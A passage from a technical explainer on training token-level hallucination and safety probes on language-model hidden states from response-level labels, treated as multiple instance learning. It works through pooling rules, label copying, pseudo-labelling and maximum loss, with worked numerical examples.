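# Training token-level probes from response-level labels as multiple instance learning

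## One label per response, one score per token

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token, the model computes internal vectors of numbers. A small classifier trained on these vectors, called a probe, can often detect whether the text is false, unsafe or flawed in some other way. Because a probe can score each token separately, it could in principle identify the one wrong date in an otherwise correct paragraph.

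Training a probe to do that directly requires examples in which someone has marked the wrong dates. Developers more often have a single label for the whole response, which doesn't show where the problem is. Multiple instance learning is the branch of machine learning that works from such labels. It treats the response as a bag of tokens and trains the token scorer from the bag's label alone. Most work applying it to language models concerns hallucination, meaning fluent text that is false or that the model's source documents do not support, though the set-up fits unsafe text equally well.

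### Hidden states, probes and token scores

Each layer of a large language model produces one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. The model processes text from left to right, so a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The hidden state of a full stop can therefore contain information about the whole sentence it ends.

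A probe takes the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ of token $i$ at one chosen layer and returns a single number, while the language model itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b,$$

where training sets the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and the bias $b$. The result $z_i$, called a logit, can be any real number. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, so a positive logit means "more likely at fault than not". The term "token score" covers both forms, since the sigmoid never changes which of two tokens ranks higher. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, attach a linear probe of exactly this form about 95% of the way up the model's layers.

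A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts a small neural network in the middle:

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}^\top \max(0,\ W\mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{c}) + b,$$

with the maximum acting on each entry separately. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, use a two-layer version with 256 hidden units in their method, HaMI. An MLP can respond to combinations of features that a single weighted sum misses. It also has far more parameters to fit from the same labels.

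Suppose someone asks where and when Marie Curie was born, and the model answers "She was born in Warsaw in 1871 ." Warsaw is right, but the year was 1867, and a grader labels the response wrong. Suppose also that a half-trained probe gives the eight tokens these scores:

| Token | She | was | born | in | Warsaw | in | 1871 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
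| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Real tokenizers often split a year into two or more tokens, but this example treats 1871 as one to keep the arithmetic short. The probe's scores are about right. The offending token, the one that makes the response bad, gets the highest score. The full stop gets the second highest, which is plausible because its hidden state already contains the wrong year.

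The usual metric for such scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so subtracting 5 from every logit in the table would not change it, even though the probe would then rate no token as likely to be at fault.

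Studies differ in what they count as a case when they compute AUROC. Within the Curie response, the token 1871 scores higher than the other seven, so the token-level AUROC is 1. Niu, Haddadi and Pang rank whole responses. Obeso and colleagues rank entities such as names and dates, giving each the highest score among its tokens. Their linear probe, trained on entity-level labels, reached 0.85 on long answers by Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.72 to 0.76 for measures of the model's own uncertainty. A response-level AUROC of 0.85 would not be comparable, because a probe could reach it while giving its highest scores to the wrong words.

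### What the two kinds of label cost

A response-level label is one bit per response. These labels are easy to get for trivia-style questions, because the dataset already includes the right answer and a second language model can compare the response with it. Niu, Haddadi and Pang use GPT-4.1 as the grader, and Fujikawa and Sato (2026) use GPT-5 mini in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*. For long answers with no reference, Fujikawa and Sato had GPT-5 mini judge from its own knowledge, which is just as easy but less reliable.

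A span label marks the tokens that contain an error, so an annotator has to find the error and decide where it begins and ends. For *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled spans by hand in 17,790 responses that models had written from supplied documents, a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The annotators had degrees in English, communications and related fields, and earned 25 dollars an hour. Two of them marked each response independently, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time at the response level and 78.8% at the span level.

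One of the corpus's examples suggests why the second figure is lower. The source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and gives weeks 24 to 30 as the best time for pictures. The model's response merges the two and gives weeks 20 to 32 as the best time for pictures. The annotation covers the whole phrase, from "between" to "pictures", but a second careful reader could reasonably have marked only the two numbers.

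Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate in *When Models Lie, We Learn* that the span labels for RAGTruth's question-answering part cost 3,000 dollars. That part has 5,934 responses, so at the stated wage the estimate allows each annotator about 36 seconds per response, which looks low. Even several times that sum would be modest for a company that trains language models. Labels can also be reused across models. Obeso and colleagues found that a detector for Mistral-Small-24B learned about as well from annotated responses by Llama-3.1-8B as from Mistral's own, with AUROC within 0.02. The price of span labels for one dataset is therefore a weaker argument for response labels than it first appears.

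The stronger argument for training on response-level labels is that few span-labelled datasets exist, and each new kind of fault, domain or language needs its own. *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a token-level hallucination detector, describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark its authors know of with human span labels fine enough for token-level evaluation. For safety classifiers, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) names collecting token-level annotations as a main obstacle. Strong language models can also annotate spans, but they cost money and make errors. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) found GPT-5 too expensive for annotation at scale and used it only for small evaluation sets.

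### Bags, instances and the standard assumption

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, studied a drug design problem in which they had to learn about parts from labels on wholes. A drug molecule works by fitting into a pocket of a larger molecule, and it can take many shapes as its bonds rotate. The laboratory measures the activity of the molecule as a whole, so a chemist who sees activity knows that at least one shape fits but not which one.

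They compare this to a locksmith who wants to know what kind of key opens a supply room. Each staff member hands over a whole key chain, and one key on it works, but the locksmith isn't allowed to try the keys in the door.

Their test data came from two sets of 92 and 102 molecules, which human judges had labeled as smelling of musk or not. Each shape became a list of 166 numbers, mostly distances from a central point to the molecule's surface. Algorithms that did not account for the ambiguity performed very poorly. The best algorithm, designed to identify the shapes responsible for the smell, predicted 89% of cases correctly. With so few molecules, there was a real risk of tuning the method to the data. The three authors acknowledged this and tried to limit the risk by developing on artificial data first.

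Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) wrote of "positive and negative bags of instances", and the vocabulary stuck. A bag is a group that carries one label. An instance is a member of the group with no label of its own. For a token probe the bag is the response, and the instances are its tokens, each represented by its hidden state. What connects the two levels is the standard assumption: a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is positive. Write $Y$ for the response label and $y_i$ for the unknown label of token $i$, with 1 for bad and 0 for fine. Then, in the compact form that Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, give it,

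$$Y = \max_i\, y_i.$$

If $Y = 0$, every $y_i$ must be 0, so a correct response of eight tokens gives eight exact token labels. All the difficulty comes from positive bags, where $Y = 1$ and any pattern of token labels except all zeros is possible. This leaves 255 candidates for the Curie response.

Some datasets satisfy the assumption by construction. For example, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) derives response labels from RAGTruth by counting a response as hallucinated if it contains at least one annotated span. The assumption may not hold when a grader judges the response as a whole, since a response can be bad because of something it leaves out.

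How hard positive bags are to learn from depends largely on how many positive instances they hold. In their survey *Multiple Instance Learning*, Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) call positive instances "witnesses" and their share in positive bags the witness rate. For text, this is the share of offending tokens in positive responses. The Curie response alone has a witness rate of 1 in 8, or 12.5%, while a 400-token biography with the same single offending token has a rate of 0.25%.

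When the witness rate is high, the bag's label is correct for nearly every instance, and ordinary supervised learning with some label noise is adequate. When it is low, positive and negative bags look almost alike, and any method that averages over the bag loses the signal from the few positive tokens. Hallucinations seem to have a low witness rate. RAGTruth's 7,664 hallucinated responses contain 14,289 marked spans, an average of fewer than two per response, and Min and colleagues had to give hallucinated tokens extra weight in training because they were so rare.

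Text differs from the textbook setting because tokens are ordered and depend on one another, whereas Ilse and colleagues assume that the instances in a bag are unordered and independent. A token's hidden state already reflects the words before it, so a rule that ignores order loses less than one might expect. For the same reason, evidence of an error can appear in the hidden states of later tokens, as with the full stop above.

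### Pooling scores or pooling hidden states

The Curie response has one label and eight scores, so training needs a pooling rule, which combines the scores into one. The choice of rule can change how the response is classified. The eight logits sum to −12, so their mean is −1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.18. Mean pooling therefore classifies the response as fine. The maximum logit is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, so max pooling classifies the response as wrong.

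The other seven logits sum to −13, so the mean is positive only if the logit for the token 1871 exceeds 13, and a longer response would require an even higher logit. The maximum is too sensitive, because one stray logit above zero is enough to flag an entirely correct response.

There is also a choice about when to pool. Fujikawa and Sato set out the two orders side by side. In instance-based pooling the probe $f$ scores every token and the rule then combines the scores:

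$$S = \mathrm{pool}\big(f(\mathbf{h}_1), \dots, f(\mathbf{h}_T)\big).$$

In embedding-based pooling the rule first combines the hidden states into one vector, and a classifier scores that vector once:

$$S = f\big(\mathrm{pool}(\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_T)\big).$$

HaMI scores each token before pooling, while Fujikawa and Sato's detector passes each hidden state through a small shared layer, pools the resulting vectors and computes one score from the pooled vector.

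With a linear probe and the mean, it makes no difference whether we score or pool first, because the average of $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i + b$ over the tokens equals $\mathbf{w}^\top$ times the average hidden state, plus $b$. With the maximum, the order can change the result. Take two tokens with the two-dimensional hidden states (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a probe with weights (1, 1) and bias −3. Each token scores −1, so scoring first gives a maximum of −1 and the verdict "fine". Taking the maximum of each entry first gives the vector (2, 2), which scores 1 and gets the verdict "wrong". That vector combines entries from both tokens, which may help in judging the response but means the score can't be attributed to a single token.

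Ilse and colleagues describe the trade-off similarly. Scoring instances before pooling gives each a number that can be used to find the "key instances" that trigger the bag label. They also cite earlier work that favours pooling first when only the bag's label matters, because an instance scorer trained without instance labels may be inaccurate and introduce errors into the bag's predicted label.

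### The loss, and which tokens it reaches

Training needs a measure of how wrong the current verdict is. The standard one is binary cross-entropy. With $P = \sigma(S)$ as the predicted probability that the response is bad,

$$L = -\,Y \log P - (1-Y)\log(1-P).$$

For a response with $Y = 1$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log P$, which grows without limit as $P$ approaches 0. The Curie response has a loss of 1.70 under mean pooling, which classifies it as fine, and 0.31 under max pooling. Span labels would give every token its own cross-entropy term, and Min and colleagues average these terms over the response. A response label gives only one term, and the pooling rule determines which tokens receive its gradient.

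Training lowers the loss by small repeated changes to $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, in the direction given by the gradient, the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter. When the probe scores first and is linear, the gradient for $\mathbf{w}$ is a sum over tokens:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\mathbf{h}_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (P - Y)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i}.$$

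The factor $\partial L/\partial z_i$ measures how much the loss would change if token $i$'s logit rose a little. If it is zero, that token's hidden state does not contribute to the update.

Under the mean, each of the eight tokens in the Curie response gets a gradient of (0.18 − 1)/8, or about −0.10. The minus sign means that a higher logit would lower the loss, so the update pushes the logits of "She" and "Warsaw" up as hard as the logit of "1871". Under the maximum, "1871" gets −0.27 and the other seven tokens get zero. Their scores may still change, because all tokens share $\mathbf{w}$ and an update for one hidden state also affects the scores of similar ones.

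### Judging the response and locating the fault

A set of responses with one label each can be used to judge new responses and to localize, which means scoring the offending tokens higher than the other tokens in the same response. The training loss measures only performance on the first task.

If we swap two scores in the table, so that "Warsaw" gets 1 and "1871" gets −1, the mean is still −1.5 and the maximum is still 1. The verdicts and losses are therefore the same. The probe classifies this response as well as before, but its highest score is now on "Warsaw", the one fact the model got right, instead of on the error. If we train with the maximum, the next update will raise the score for "Warsaw" further.

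Carbonneau and colleagues point out that once a method that works under the standard assumption has found one witness in a positive bag, its errors on the remaining instances do not affect the bag's predicted label. But in a negative bag, a single false positive makes the predicted label wrong. If 1% of the instances in every negative bag are false positives, instance accuracy on those bags is 99% and bag accuracy is zero. Carbonneau and colleagues also conclude from earlier comparisons that the best bag classifier is rarely the best instance classifier. Those comparisons used older algorithms on problems such as images and molecules, so they give reason to suspect the same of token probes but don't establish it.

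The probe can learn whether "Warsaw" or "1871" is the error in the Curie response only from other responses. If the training set also contains correct biographies of people born in Warsaw, a high score on the city raises the loss on each of them, so training pushes the probe to score "1871" high instead. But if every response that mentions Warsaw happens to contain an error, a high score on the city doesn't conflict with any label.

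## Copying the response label to every token, and correcting the copies with pseudo-labels

The simplest way to train a token scorer from response labels is to ignore the bags and give every token its response's label. The probe is then trained with one cross-entropy term per token. All eight tokens of the Curie response get the label 1, including "She" and "Warsaw", and every token of a correct response gets 0. This is known as single-instance learning in the multiple-instance literature.

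In the Curie response, the gradient on token $i$'s logit is $(p_i - 1)/8$, where $p_i$ is the token's probability. This is −0.12 for "She" and −0.03 for "1871", so the update is largest for the tokens that the probe already rates as harmless. But "She" also occurs in correct biographies, where its label is 0 and the update lowers its score. The score settles where the two effects balance, and it needs to settle below the score of a wrong year for the probe to tell them apart.

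### What a probe learns from one-sided noise

Under the standard assumption, the only wrong copied labels are the 1s on ordinary tokens of bad responses, which should be 0s. Every token in a correct response should be labeled 0, and offending tokens occur only in bad responses, so their 1s are right. The wrong labels make up a fraction $1-w$ of the copied 1s, where $w$ is the witness rate (a scalar, not the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$). In the Curie response, seven of the eight labels are wrong.

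Let $p_{\text{ord}}(\mathbf{h})$ be the density of hidden states among ordinary tokens and $p_{\text{off}}(\mathbf{h})$ the density among offending ones. Suppose that ordinary tokens look alike in good and bad responses, meaning that their hidden states follow the same distribution in both. A token from a good response then has density $p_{\text{ord}}$, and a token from a bad response has the mixture $(1-w)\,p_{\text{ord}} + w\,p_{\text{off}}$. The copied labels ask the probe to tell these two sources apart, and the best it can do is to learn the ratio of their densities:

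$$R(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{(1-w)\,p_{\text{ord}}(\mathbf{h}) + w\,p_{\text{off}}(\mathbf{h})}{p_{\text{ord}}(\mathbf{h})} = (1-w) + w\,r(\mathbf{h}), \qquad r(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{p_{\text{off}}(\mathbf{h})}{p_{\text{ord}}(\mathbf{h})}.$$

A probe trained on true token labels would learn $r$. Since $w$ is positive, $R$ rises whenever $r$ rises, so the two probes rank tokens in the same order and have the same token-level AUROC.

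The scores themselves differ a good deal. If good and bad responses supply equally many tokens, the probability that a token carries a copied 1 is $R/(1+R)$. Take a witness rate of 5% and a hidden state that is 100 times as common among offending tokens as among ordinary ones. Then $R = 0.95 + 0.05 \times 100 = 5.95$ and the probability is 0.86. A hidden state that never occurs among offending tokens has $r = 0$ and still gets 0.49. The same calculation for other witness rates gives:

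| Ratio $r$ | $w$ = 50% | $w$ = 5% | $w$ = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

These numbers are the probabilities that a token came from a bad response, not that the token itself is offending. In the 5% case, only 2.5% of all tokens are offending. The probability that a token is one of them is 0.72 at $r = 100$, where the probe outputs 0.86, and zero at $r = 0$, where the probe outputs 0.49.

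The last column is the 400-token biography with one wrong token. The order is still right, but a strong sign of error and no sign at all differ by only 0.06, and chance differences between tokens can easily be that large in a finite training set. The formula doesn't rule out label copying at low witness rates, but the method needs more data as the rate falls.

Copied labels are also harder for a linear probe to fit. If $\log r$ is linear in the hidden state, a linear probe can fit true token labels exactly. With copied labels, the probe has to fit $\log\big((1-w) + wr\big)$, which is nearly flat for ordinary tokens and bends upwards only when $r$ approaches $1/w$. A linear probe fits this curve badly, but an MLP can fit the bend. *Multi Instance Learning For Unbalanced Data* (2018) reports that known problems of label copying with linear classifiers are much less likely with neural networks,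 based on a synthetic dataset and image patches labelled from captions.

### How much independence the argument needs

Ordinary tokens look alike in good and bad responses if every token is drawn independently from the same distribution. Blum and Kalai (*A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, 1998) proved that in this case, any concept class learnable under one-sided random noise is also learnable from bags.

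Copying a response's label to each of its tokens turns multiple instance learning into learning with noisy labels. In a response of $n$ tokens, an ordinary token gets the wrong label exactly when at least one of the other $n-1$ tokens is offending. If each token is offending independently with probability $q$, this happens with probability $1-(1-q)^{n-1}$. That probability doesn't depend on the token's own hidden state, so all ordinary tokens are equally likely to be mislabeled.

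By the same formula, correct tokens get the wrong label more often in longer responses. If 1% of tokens are errors, a correct token gets the wrong label 7% of the time in eight-token responses and 98% of the time in 400-token responses, because almost every response that long contains an error.

Real hidden states are not independent. Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. Each bag may have its own distribution of instances, but at least a fraction $\gamma > 0$ of every negative instance's appearances must be in negative bags. When bag labels are copied to instances, a positive instance is then labeled 1 every time it appears, while a negative instance is labeled 1 at most $1-\gamma$ of the time. A classifier that estimates these frequencies well enough therefore ranks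 positive instances above negative ones.

In their example of a violation, the object of interest is a spoon. Every photograph with a spoon also has a fork, and no photograph has a fork without a spoon. The fork is like the word "Warsaw" when it appears only in bad responses.

Doran and Ray tested the ranking claim on two-dimensional points from two overlapping clouds. They looked for the smallest training set that let a standard linear classifier reach an AUROC of 0.95 in at least half of 100 trials. They found one even for very small $\gamma$, though the number of examples needed grew steadily as $\gamma$ shrank. At $\gamma = 0.1$ with uniform noise, nine in ten negative points were labeled 1. The classifier still ranked the points well, but it called nearly all of them positive, so its accuracy never rose above 50.2% regardless of how much data they added.

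This proof assumes that an instance's features determine whether it is positive. A hidden state at one layer may not determine that, and then the two conditions interact. Suppose a harmless hidden state is $u$ times as common among the ordinary tokens of bad responses as among the tokens of good ones. Its ratio is then $R = (1-w)u$. With $w = 0.05$ and $u = 7$, $R$ is 6.65, above the 5.95 of a token with strong signs of error, so a city that happens to appear seven times as often in bad answers would rank above the wrong date.

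*Oral cancer detection and interpretation* (Koriakina, Sladoje and colleagues, 2022) reports results both where the condition is met and where it appears to be broken. It compares label copying with attention pooling, which learns a weight for each instance and is explained in a later section. One dataset consisted of handwritten digits, coloured and blurred to resemble cells, in 24 bags of thousands of images each. The digit 4 appeared only in positive bags, where it made up 5, 10 or 20% of the images. All other digits appeared in both kinds of bag. On average, copying matched or beat attention for both bags and single images, and with two of the three network designs it still did well when only 5% of the images were 4s. The share of images it flagged was roughly equal to the true share of 4s.

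The other dataset held real cells from 24 patients, 12 of them with oral cancer. Label copying classified more than 90% of patients correctly on average. But a specialist examined 117 sets of the 36 highest-scoring cells from patients whom either method had classified as ill, and found nothing suspicious in 93 of them. Many of the cells were normal surface cells, probably because, according to Koriakina and colleagues, these happened to be more frequent in the patients with cancer. This corresponds to a large $u$. Such chance differences can easily arise with only 24 patients, and a probe trained on a few hundred responses about similar topics runs the same risk.

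### Errors in the response label itself

The discussion so far has treated the response label as correct. Developers often produce this label automatically, which papers also call weak supervision, but the label still doesn't show which tokens are at fault. For example, *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) automatically labels Llama-2-7B's answers to questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the given passage. A response counts as grounded if it contains a reference answer word for word, or if its sentence embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.72 with that of a reference answer. For unanswerable questions, the model has to decline. A second model, Mistral-7B, also judges each response against the passage.

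Salehmohamed and colleagues store both labels but train their probes on Mistral's label. Each of their five probes gives one score for the whole response. On 5,000 held-out responses, the AUROC ranged from 0.74, for a small network that takes the average of all hidden states, to 0.86, for a transformer that processes the tokens of each layer and then compares layers. They also propose scoring each token during generation, but they had no token labels to test this. The small network was also trained only on averages, so a single token's vector would be a new kind of input for it.

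If someone copies such labels to tokens, the grader's mistakes matter in different ways. Suppose the reference answer is "Warsaw". The word-for-word rule finds it in the Curie response and labels the response grounded, so "1871" gets a 0 and the noise is no longer one-sided. Let $v$ be the share of offending tokens in responses labelled good. The ratio becomes

$$R = \frac{(1-w) + w\,r}{(1-v) + v\,r},$$

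which still rises with $r$ as long as $w$ is greater than $v$. The order survives, but the gap narrows. If a fifth of the responses labelled good are really bad, with 5% of their tokens at fault, then $v$ is 1%, and a token with $r = 100$ drops from 0.86 to 0.75. No token can get a ratio above $w/v = 5$, however clear the sign of error.

False alarms do less harm. If a fifth of the responses labelled bad are really fine, the witness rate falls from 5% to 4% and the same token gets 0.83. The condition for learning to label instances in Doran and Ray (2016), *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, explicitly allows positive bags with no positive instance. For training a token probe, a grader that is somewhat too strict therefore seems preferable to one that misses errors.

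### Relabelling the tokens

Label copying leaves every ordinary token of a bad response with a label that is known to be doubtful. Once a probe has trained on the copies, its own scores are a guess at which of those labels are wrong. Pseudo-labelling puts the guesses in place of the copies and trains again. For a token probe the procedure is:

1. Give every token its response's label and train the probe.
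2. Score all tokens of the bad responses. Label a token 1 if its logit is above 0, and 0 otherwise.
3. If this leaves a bad response without any 1, give a 1 to its highest-scoring token.
4. Keep 0 for every token of the good responses.
5. Train again on the new labels, and repeat from step 2 until no label changes.

This is mi-SVM, one of two methods that Andrews, Tsochantaridis and Hofmann (2002) introduced in *Support Vector Machines for Multiple-Instance Learning*, with a probe in place of their classifier. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that looks for the widest possible margin between two classes. With instance labels $y_i$ written as −1 and 1, mi-SVM solves

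$$\min_{\{y_i\}}\ \min_{\mathbf{w},\,b,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far instance $\mathbf{x}_i$ falls short of the margin, and $C$ sets how heavily that shortfall is penalised. Unlike the objective of an ordinary SVM, this one has an outer minimum over every labelling that the standard assumption allows. Even moderate datasets have too many possible labellings for finding the exact optimum to be practical, so Andrews and colleagues alternate between fitting the classifier and updating the labels.

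The table below shows one round on the Curie response. The last two rows compare the gradients on each logit, $p_i - y_i$, omitting the common factor of 1/8.

| Token | She | was | born | in | Warsaw | in | 1871 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Copied label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pseudo-label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
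| Gradient, copied | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.88 | −0.88 | −0.73 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.50 |
| Gradient, pseudo | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.27 | 0.50 |

Changing only the labels lowers the average loss from 1.85 to 0.22. The next update raises the logit of "1871" and lowers the logits of all the other tokens. The full stop, whose logit was exactly on the threshold, gets the strongest downward push.

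If all the logits were 2 lower, none would be above 0, and step 2 would label every token in the response 0. Step 3 would then restore the label 1 to "1871", since its logit of −1 would be the highest. Without this rule, the loop could end with every token in the training set labeled 0, leaving no positive examples to train the probe on.

Andrews and colleagues' other method, MI-SVM, trains on a single instance from each positive bag. It starts with the average of the bag's instances and, after each fit, switches to the instance with the highest score. On the Curie response, it would train first on the mean of the eight hidden states and then on "1871" alone. Training with a maximum loss does much the same, but chooses the token again at every gradient step.

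They recommend mi-SVM for an accurate instance classifier and MI-SVM for classifying new bags, but they report results only for bags, and these don't settle when each method is better. On the two musk datasets, mi-SVM classified 87.4% and 83.6% of molecules correctly, against 77.9% and 84.3% for MI-SVM. On seven sets of medical abstracts, which they cut into passages of up to 50 words, they found no significant difference between the two methods. Changing how many labels they updated at a time led to different final solutions.

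Doran and Ray (2014) evaluated predictions for single instances in 12 image problems with known instance labels. mi-SVM, MI-SVM and two related methods labelled image segments more accurately than copying did, but copying matched the best of them on AUROC. For these images, relabelling improved the threshold between positive and negative but not the ranking, as expected from the derivation above when training data are plentiful. Doran and Ray suggest that specialized methods might still help when data are scarce, which is roughly the case for a token probe with a low witness rate.

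### Choosing the new labels

The threshold of 0.5 in step 2 can fail when more of the training tokens come from bad responses than from good ones. Suppose 60% come from bad responses and $w = 0.05$. An ideal probe trained on the copied labels then gives a clearly ordinary token a probability of 0.59, compared with 0.49 if the classes were balanced. Every token scores above 0.5, so no label changes and the loop stops after one round with the copied labels it started from. Weighting the two classes equally avoids this, as does a higher threshold, if there is some way to choose it.

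The usual alternative is to give a 1 to a fixed fraction of the tokens in each bad response, such as the top-scoring 5%, and a 0 to the others. This can't stall in the same way, because it depends only on the order of the scores, but it requires a guess at the witness rate. A fraction of 25% marks two tokens in the Curie response, the year and the full stop. In the 400-token biography, a fraction of 5% marks 20 tokens, at least 19 of them wrongly.

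Soft labels replace the 0s and 1s with probabilities, so that a doubtful token counts for less. A probe can't simply use its own current probabilities, though. The gradient $p_i - y_i$ is then zero for every token and training on bad responses stops. Some outside information has to stay in the target. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) mixes the two:

$$t_i = \beta\,\tilde{y}_i + (1-\beta)\,\hat{y}_i,$$

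where $\tilde{y}_i$ is a fixed soft pseudo-label, $\hat{y}_i$ the classifier's current prediction and $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1. Its items are whole statements, each with one hidden state, and the soft label is the language model's own uncertainty about whether the statement is true.

The same formula would work for tokens, with the copied label as $\tilde{y}_i$. At $\beta = 0.8$, the target for "Warsaw" would be 0.85. If the target is held constant during the step, the gradient is $\beta(p_i - \tilde{y}_i)$, so the mixture weakens the push towards a wrong label but never reverses it. That may be why *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* adds a second loss term designed for noisy labels.

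In the loop above, the probe labels its own training data. Alternatively, a teacher probe can be trained first and frozen, and a student probe trained on its labels. The student's mistakes then can't affect the labels, but any mistakes the teacher made are never corrected.

### When early mistakes confirm themselves

With the swapped scores from before, 1 on "Warsaw" and −1 on "1871", the threshold labels "Warsaw" 1 and "1871" 0. The next round then trains the probe to score the correct city higher and the wrong year lower. Copied labels would at least have pushed both scores up, and a maximum loss would not have pushed the year's score either way. Relabelling trains the probe on its own wrong guess, so it will make the same guess with more confidence.

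Training on pseudo-labels can make a whole language model less accurate. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) tried it on a small model that reads product images and text. The model answered each question seven times, and if enough answers agreed, the majority answer became the label. The model trained on these labels before producing the next set, and its accuracy fell. The paper attributes the drop to the seven answers being too alike, so that the majority reflected the model's bias and each round strengthened it.

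*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found a similar collapse in mathematics, where training came to reward a model for giving consistent answers even when they were false. Taking the majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, kept training stable with about the same performance. This supports using a frozen teacher, although a linear probe on fixed hidden states is a much simpler learner than these models.

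A token probe also has a protection that they lacked, since the tokens of good responses keep their correct label of 0 in every round. But these labels can correct only some mistakes. If a city appears in no good response, a wrong label on it remains, just as it does under copying.

### Token labels in recent detectors

Recent token-level hallucination detectors mostly get their labels from a stronger language model, and none of the four described next trains from response labels alone. The stronger model reads each response and lists the false passages, and software maps these to tokens, as in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026). Min and colleagues ask the same critic model several times per response to even out its variation. These labels are also guesses, but the stronger model can check the text against evidence, which a probe relabelling its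 own training data can't do.

Obeso and colleagues faced the copying problem on a smaller scale, where each bag is a span of a few tokens. Their labels mark whole entities, and an annotated span is often longer than the actual error, so giving every token the span's label again creates one-sided noise. The noise is far milder than in a whole response, because the witness rate in a three-token span is at least a third. Obeso and colleagues keep the copied labels and add a loss term on the highest-scoring token in each span.

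Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, train on entity labels from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Their loss includes a penalty that keeps all but a few token scores low. On long factual answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they report an AUROC of 0.953 for an MLP probe and 0.902 for a linear one. The accuracy column repeats both figures to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Both probes were trained on span labels, so the comparison is only between probe designs.

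*NExT-Guard* (2026), which presents a safety filter, is the closest work to this subject. It describes building token labels from labels that mark a whole text as safe or unsafe. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, re-expresses each hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. A token gets the pseudo-label 1 if its text is unsafe and at least one feature from a chosen set is active on it; otherwise it gets 0. A random forest, a vote among many decision trees, then learns to predict these pseudo-labels from a wider pool of features.

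The tokens are labelled only once. The features sometimes fire on safe text too. For example, they might fire on "kill" in instructions for stopping a computer program. Those tokens still get a 0 because the text is labelled safe. In an unsafe text, the rule changes the copied 1 to 0 on every token where no chosen feature is active, which raises the witness rate among the remaining 1s. However, a harmful token that the features miss also gets a 0, an error that plain copying would not have made.

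## Training on the highest-scoring tokens

Pseudo-labelling gives every token of a bad response a label, and many of those labels are wrong. A maximum loss leaves them blank. It compares the response's label with the highest token score and ignores the rest:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}\big(Y,\ \max_i p_i\big) = -\,Y\log \max_i p_i - (1-Y)\log\big(1-\max_i p_i\big).$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy from before. Taking the maximum over probabilities or over logits gives the same loss. The formula is the standard assumption, $Y = \max_i y_i$, with predictions in place of the unknown token labels.

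A low loss requires every token in a good response to score low, but requires only that at least one token in a bad response score high. At a loss of 0.05, the highest token probability is 0.049 in a good response and 0.95 in a bad one. The other tokens in the bad response can have any score up to 0.95.

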